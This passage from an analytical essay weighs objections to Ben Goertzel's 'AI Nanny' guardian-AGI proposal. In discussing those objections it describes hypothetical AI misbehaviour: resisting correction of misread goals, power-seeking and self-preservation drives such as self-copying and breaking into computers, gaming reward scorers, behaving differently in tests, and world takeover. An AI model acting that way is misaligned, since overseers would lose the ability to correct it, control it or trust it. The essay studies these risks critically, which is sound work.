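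Each of these steps depends on there being no "defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are *situational*, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are *motivational*, meaning that those who could take the next step don't want to, or somebody prevents it. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any.

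His examples already come close to a guardian AGI. Humans might prevent AI by legal, financial or military means, they might design AI+ systems that are disinclined to create successors, or those systems might themselves have the power to stop progress. In the 2012 paper, Goertzel combines these possibilities in a single AI+ that people deliberately build, which doesn't make itself superintelligent and stops everyone else from building a superintelligence.

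Chalmers doubted that active prevention of superintelligence could succeed indefinitely, and human motives do change. But an AI Nanny could make even a brief reluctance last, because people would need to agree only for long enough to build it. It would then enforce their decision on later generations who may not share it.

But the Nanny would have to come first. Chalmers allowed that a Singularity might be inevitable if the first AI+ greatly valued creating still more intelligent machines. If other AI+ systems already existed, they might control it. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that their government wouldn't try it, because holding back would make it more likely that a foreign power built AI first. A working Nanny would end that rivalry, but its builders would have to finish it while the rivalry continued.

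Goertzel's abstract allows for a Nanny that prevents the Singularity forever and for one that delays it until people understand it better. The permanent version is more clearly a defeater, because a single 200-year guard period might only postpone the Singularity to a date that still fits Chalmers's prediction, which allowed for centuries.

The temporary version is easier to defend as advice, and readers in the symposium treated it as advice. Awret (2012), the guest editor, placed the Nanny in his *Introduction* among the answers to Chalmers's question of how to design AI for a good outcome. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, his reply to the commentaries, also read it as a proposal for a favourable Singularity and thought it deserved serious consideration. The same idea is therefore both a forecast of why a Singularity might not happen and a plan for a better one. Because a forecast can include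 outcomes its author dislikes, Goertzel could discuss a permanent Nanny and still hold that very long restrictions are undesirable.

A month later, in February 2012, Goertzel and Pitt argued that there were options besides throttling AGI development and plunging recklessly into the unknown. An AI Nanny would throttle development severely, so Goertzel was evidently still considering more than one approach.

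### A looser guardian in 2015

At the end of 2015, Goertzel still defended a looser form of the guardian. In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) reviewed a book of the same main title by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who feared that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity. Goertzel thought this less likely than Bostrom did. He thought AGI had a good chance of saving people from terrorists armed with other advanced technologies, and he again suggested a temporary "AGI Nanny".

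He admitted that this would be "a kind of 'police state'". But he thought it would differ greatly from past police states if it combined policing with compassionate ethics, an end to material scarcity and the pursuit of a good Singularity. He said the argument had weaknesses, but felt they were fewer and smaller than those in Bostrom's.

The Nanny's task had grown since 2011. It would protect humanity while more advanced AGI emerged "in a relatively measured way", and might manage the transition to and through a Singularity. But a guardian only mildly smarter than people could supervise the early stages and then fall far behind the machines it supervised. To stay in charge throughout, it would have to become much more intelligent, which it could not do rapidly under the earlier design.

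Goertzel also suggested that something like the Nanny could emerge half-spontaneously, without anyone setting out to build it, from AI-powered "sousveillance" on the internet, in which ordinary people watch one another and those in power. No single group of builders would then be in charge, but much of the protection Goertzel had designed would be lost. A guardian that nobody planned would have no preprogrammed goals, and so no deadline, no duty to listen and no instruction to hand over control.

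Elsewhere in the review, Goertzel argued for decentralization. Bostrom had considered a tightly controlled international project, perhaps with its scientists cut off from the outside world, and Goertzel objected to such elites, as he had in 2012. He still preferred open-source work, such as his own project, OpenCog. Open-source work would probably lead to several AGIs in different places that had to coordinate with one another, and he guessed that this would prevent disasters better than a single project would.

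That is hard to combine with the Nanny of 2011, which must control the world and stop any technology that threatens its position. A group of AGIs might share the guardian's role, but they would have to agree on what to forbid and when to stop. Goertzel also could not rely on governments to set up a single guardian. In 2011 he expected them to cooperate more easily once the dangers became apparent, but by 2015 he doubted that they could regulate AGI, which he thought was much harder to control than nuclear weapons.

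He had also become doubtful about fixed goals. He now favoured a theory of "open-ended intelligence", developed by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, in which goals are at best a limited description of what some intelligent systems do. He argued that an AGI that kept the same goals through every change to itself would probably be weaker than rivals that didn't. The Nanny is supposed to have no rivals, but if it missed one, it could lose to that rival because of the same fixed goals that make it predictable.

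The review is 11 years old, so it is weak evidence of what Goertzel thinks today about pausing AI or putting a single guardian in charge of it.

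## What are the main objections, and how well do the replies hold?

Most of the objections on record are to the AI Nanny. The readers Goertzel mentions in the 2004 essay objected to parts other than the Steward, such as his account of Friendly AI. Goertzel himself was the Steward's harshest critic, because he feared that a power bloc would build it. By 2011 he had discussed the Nanny with many people. He listed fourteen of their objections, replied to each, and found none compelling. Several apply equally to the Steward, because it too would need fixed goals and worldwide surveillance.

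### Is a guardian much easier to build than Friendly AI?

Goertzel's case depends heavily on the claim that a guardian is easier to build than a self-improving AGI that keeps good values. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed this in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). They argued, according to the survey *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019), that making a guardian safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of self-improving AI.

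Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that a Nanny's goals would be much easier to define than those of a freer machine. A Nanny needs precisely specified goals because it must stop other AGIs from taking control and avoid harming human interests itself. If it were told only to prevent dangerous technology, for example, it could close every university. To rule that out, its builders would have to tell it what people value in education and research, and then do the same for everything else it might damage.

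Someone had already put a stronger version of the objection to Goertzel, claiming that a Nanny would be *harder* to build than a self-improving AGI that stays Friendly. As a scientist and engineer, he found this "wholly implausible". He argued that keeping goals stable through radical self-improvement raises difficult philosophical and technical problems, and that solving them would reveal engineering problems nobody can foresee yet. He added that creating something massively more intelligent than oneself probably always involves some uncertainty. He considered a Nanny, by comparison, "merely" a very difficult and very large project.

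This is a good reply about making goals last, but it hardly addresses the difficulty of choosing the right goals. A guardian needs the right goals too, and it would control the world's robots while people found out whether they had chosen well. So Goertzel is probably right that a guardian is easier, though by less than he suggests. A LessWrong commenter reached a similar view in a discussion of *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov*. The commenter thought that Anissimov, a futurist writer, was right to challenge Goertzel's certainty that he could design a working Nanny, but that a Nanny would still probably take less understanding than a Friendly AI with stable goals.

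Much depends on how intelligent the guardian is. Turchin and colleagues distinguish four levels:

1. a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI;
2. a large AI, built by an international project, that relies on extensive knowledge more than on quick thinking;
3. a police force of narrow AIs;
4. the Nanny as Goertzel described it, as far above humans as humans are above apes.

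They think Goertzel's version would raise the same control problems as any other very powerful AI. With a weaker machine, people might find a balance between its ability to control research and their ability to control the machine. The comparison with apes therefore weakens Goertzel's case, and the Steward of 2004, only a bit smarter than people, is less vulnerable to this objection than the Nanny.

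### Could anyone build it from today's AI?

Some critics thought the engineering was too hard. Goertzel distinguished the difficulty of building an AGI from the difficulty of turning one into a Nanny. On the first, he cited a survey at a 2009 research conference in which many specialists thought human-level AI was possible within a few decades. He believed that people could build a Nanny in a couple of decades with an effort like the Manhattan Project. Doubts about whether AGI is possible at all have weakened considerably since then.

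Goertzel argued that turning an AGI into a Nanny would be fairly easy with a design like his own OpenCog, which stores its goals explicitly. It might be much harder if the AGI closely copied the human brain and its designers understood it poorly. He expected explicitly goal-oriented designs to reach advanced AGI first.

That expectation now looks wrong. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are trained neural networks. They aren't copies of the brain, but they fit his description of a machine that its designers understand poorly. Developers shape their behaviour by training, often by rewarding good answers, and can't simply write in a goal. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an AGI trained by rewards will try to maximize them in any way it can, so it stays safe only while people can withhold the rewards when it fails to do what they want. A Nanny trained this way might learn to please whoever scored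 its work instead of to protect people, and once it controlled the world, it could control the scoring too.

The guardian's builders might not be able to tell whether it has adopted human values or only appears to have done so. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that very different processes from a human's may drive the behaviour of an AGI that seems to have adopted human values. Builders who understood their network poorly would struggle to find those processes by inspecting it, and if they missed a problem, nobody could overrule a guardian of the whole world.

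Turchin and colleagues argue that a Nanny built from many networks that nobody understands would probably be rather safe, because it could not improve itself and would be too large to leak onto the internet. But opacity would do little to prevent self-improvement. Developers regularly improve networks they don't understand by training them further or building larger ones, and a Nanny that was good at AI research could presumably do the same. Opacity would also make it harder for people to check the Nanny's goals.

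Designing the AGI with explicit goals would not remove the doubt either. Goertzel and Pitt recommend giving an AGI a few stable top goals from which it derives the rest, but they admit that this doesn't guarantee it will pursue them. Other processes might sometimes take over and make it act against its stated goals. OpenCog itself mixes goal-directed and spontaneous activity.

### What if it misreads its goals or seeks power?

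One critic asked Goertzel how anyone could specify the Nanny's goals precisely. If the builders were imprecise, the machine might come to interpret its goals in a way they didn't intend, and it would then resist their attempts to correct it. Goertzel called this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". He replied that one of the Nanny's goals would be to stay open to the possibility that it was misinterpreting its other goals, but he conceded that it might misinterpret that goal too.

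A blog post in *The New Atlantis*, an American journal about technology and society, mocked the open-mindedness goal. It compared appealing to the Nanny's open mind to saying "Open the pod bay doors, please, HAL", the astronaut's request that the ship's computer refuses in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The joke is fair, because people would most need to correct the Nanny when its judgement had gone wrong, and it would use that same judgement to decide whether they were right.

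Goertzel more practically suggested learning how the machine behaves before giving it too much power. Testing would catch some mistakes, but a Nanny without power faces different choices from one that runs the world. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly point out that an AGI trained with rewards may behave well in tests but very differently elsewhere.

Another critic raised the possibility that someone would notice a fatal flaw shortly after the Nanny started work, when it was too late to fix. Goertzel's only reply was "Oops." This is candid, but it leaves one of the most serious objections unanswered. The Nanny's resistance to changing its goals would also protect the flaw. The Steward has the same problem and, unlike the Nanny, has no deadline.

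Goertzel had a better answer to the fear that the Nanny would become a selfish dictator. He argued that the saying "power corrupts" is about human psychology, and that a machine whose architecture inclines it towards certain goals has no automatic reason to replace them with greed. In 2004 he had likewise thought that an AI was unlikely to lust for power unless someone programmed it to.

But a machine could seek power without lusting for it. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI will develop "basic AI drives". Goertzel and Pitt list these as drives to be rational, to protect itself, to acquire resources, to preserve its utility function (the measure of what it is trying to achieve) and to avoid counterfeit utility, meaning a high score it has not earned. Sotala and Yampolskiy explain that extra resources help with nearly any goal, and that a machine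 that survives can go on pursuing its goals. An AGI that reasons this way may copy itself, break into other computers and take resources regardless of anyone's safety. It will also try to improve itself, even if its designers never meant it to.

Goertzel called Omohundro's paper "an instant classic" but thought its arguments were mainly evolutionary and applied to an AI competing for survival with others of roughly equal intelligence and power. The Nanny would have no such competitors unless someone sneaked one past its defences or it met alien minds.

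This reply misses the main point. Competition matters to one part of the argument, that rivals can exploit an agent that behaves irrationally, but resources and survival are useful even to a machine with no rivals. A Nanny trying to abolish disease could use more laboratories and electricity, and it could not finish the job if people switched it off. Goertzel's own design also makes power a goal, because he wanted the Nanny to remain smarter and more powerful than any human for 200 years. He has to rely on its other goals to limit that power, which brings back the problem of specifying those goals.

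Omohundro's drives help Goertzel's argument in one way. If an AI tends to protect its utility function, the Nanny is less likely to abandon its original goals, including the goal of handing over control, but it is also less likely to let anyone correct mistakes in those goals.

### Who would control the guardian?

One objection is that the builders might secretly program the Nanny to obey only them. Goertzel replied that this would be dangerous for them, since people who suspected a secret password would probably capture and torture them to get it. He added that an open, international and democratic project would make this less likely.

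The threat of torture is a poor safeguard because it could deter the builders only until they switched the machine on. If they had hidden a password in it, they could then order it to protect them. Honest builders would also be in danger, because they could not easily prove that no password existed. Openness is a much better safeguard, although reviewers would find a hidden instruction more easily in readable code than in a trained network.

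Even if the builders are honest, somebody has to put the Nanny in charge. Goertzel accepted that this would "sort of" require a world government. Either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they did in 2011, or one party would have to install the Nanny without anyone else's permission. He thought both were conceivable.

Turchin and colleagues consider conflict between countries the main problem that the Nanny leaves unsolved. If an AI built in the United States had to prevent a rival AI in China, its intervention could be an act of war. A country that expected such an AI to be built might launch a nuclear strike to stop it. They suggest that most of the world could unite peacefully and then force the remaining "rogue states" to join, or that countries might give up their sovereignty after an AI-based computer virus had devastated their infrastructure. These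 objections don't rule out a Nanny, but they make Goertzel's one-party route look reckless, because the project could start a nuclear war before the Nanny had done anything useful.

Several readers who commented on the 2011 article objected to rule by a guardian AGI. One wrote that dreams of "superhuman patriarchs" legitimize existing structures of oppression. Another predicted that elites would keep developing AI for their own purposes, without input from the masses, and that even a world government would not make the military and intelligence agencies democratic. Two thought of *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a film in which an American defence computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and takes over the world.

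The complaint about elites applies to any powerful AI, but a Nanny would make the elites' advantage much harder to reverse. Goertzel answered the general charge that the idea is odious by saying that government is odious too, but apparently necessary. He quoted Winston Churchill's remark that democracy is the worst form of government except for all the others, and asked critics for an alternative that was less odious and still moderately realistic.

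It is reasonable to ask for an alternative, but Churchill was defending a system in which voters can remove their rulers. People could not vote the Nanny out or escape it. They might also resist it. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect large-scale surveillance to meet major political opposition, and they cite an argument that people will widely sabotage a system that violates their privacy too much. Goertzel treated surveillance mainly as a technical question and replied that the technology was advancing fast for other reasons, which makes widespread surveillance more likely but no more acceptable.

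### Would it arrive in time, and would people need it?

Chalmers raised a worry that he thought Goertzel had not considered. Even if a Nanny is feasible, it is certainly much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. So by the time a Nanny reaches a given level, someone will probably have built an ordinary AI one level higher, making the Nanny obsolete.

The objection is strong because it leaves Goertzel's claim about difficulty intact. Let *A* be the time it takes to build an ordinary AGI, *N* the time for a Nanny and *F* the time for a safe self-improving AGI. Goertzel argues that *N* is less than *F*, and Chalmers that *A* is less than *N*. Both can be right, in which case

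*A* < *N* < *F*

and the ordinary AGI comes first. Suppose that turning an AGI into a Nanny takes three years and the nearest rival is one year behind. The rival then has an unguarded AGI for two years before the Nanny is ready.

To explain how the Nanny would recognize a technology smarter than itself in time to stop it, Goertzel compared the Nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison works only if the Nanny is already in charge. It also doesn't show that the Nanny could recognize a smarter technology, because chimps have never built anything smarter than their keeper. A reader of the 2011 article thought that several human-level AGIs would probably emerge around the same time, some of them warlike, and called the race "a real coin toss".

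According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged in 2012 that a dramatically self-improving AGI might be easier to create than a constrained Nanny. In doing so, they conceded much of Chalmers's argument, but they did not contradict Goertzel's earlier reply, which was about a self-improving AGI that stays Friendly.

A slightly smarter rival would not automatically win, because a working Nanny would have robots and surveillance across the world, while the rival might still be confined to a laboratory. The greatest danger comes before the Nanny takes control, when it has none of those advantages. Chalmers suggested that a worldwide project with far more resources than any other might avoid the problem, but he doubted that such coordination was feasible. A single breakaway group could make things worse than they would have been without a Nanny. Chalmers nevertheless thought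 the idea worth serious consideration. Sotala and Yampolskiy were similarly cautious, finding that the Nanny seemed promising but that it was unclear whether anyone could make it work. They left it off their list of the most promising proposals, which did include regulation.

Goertzel and Pitt thought governments very unlikely to ban AGI. They imagined an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that human-level AI is near. Before that, governments would struggle to define what they were banning, since a workshop of a dozen experts had failed to agree on a test that separates AGI from narrower AI. Afterwards, some countries might ban AGI, but others would press ahead for the benefits, and development would move faster than negotiations. A country could also break a ban on AGI more secretly than a ban on nuclear weapons, which leave traces that others can detect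 from afar. A failed ban might be worse than none, since it could shift the work to states that cared less about safety.

These are good reasons to doubt a ban, but the Nanny would face some of the same obstacles. Governments that can't agree to stop building AGI may find it no easier to agree on a machine to enforce a halt. The Nanny would also have to decide which AI research to forbid, although it could judge each project separately and revise its decisions as it learned. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a more modest use of AI, in which AI inspectors examine each country's secrets but can report only treaty violations. This would strengthen human institutions without putting a machine in charge of them.

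Goertzel's premise that nobody can practicably halt technological progress is also open to some doubt. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that international regulation has succeeded with many technologies, although they see great difficulties in applying it to AGI. Turchin and colleagues note that the world had only around 200 computer chip factories in 2019, and that AI progress might slow drastically if governments closed them. But enough computers to create an AGI may already exist, and a global authority would have to enforce the closures, so the premise may still be true. Even if it is, people may not need a Nanny if they can slow just the most dangerous kind of AI research until they learn how to do it safely. That would give them the time Goertzel wanted the Nanny to provide.
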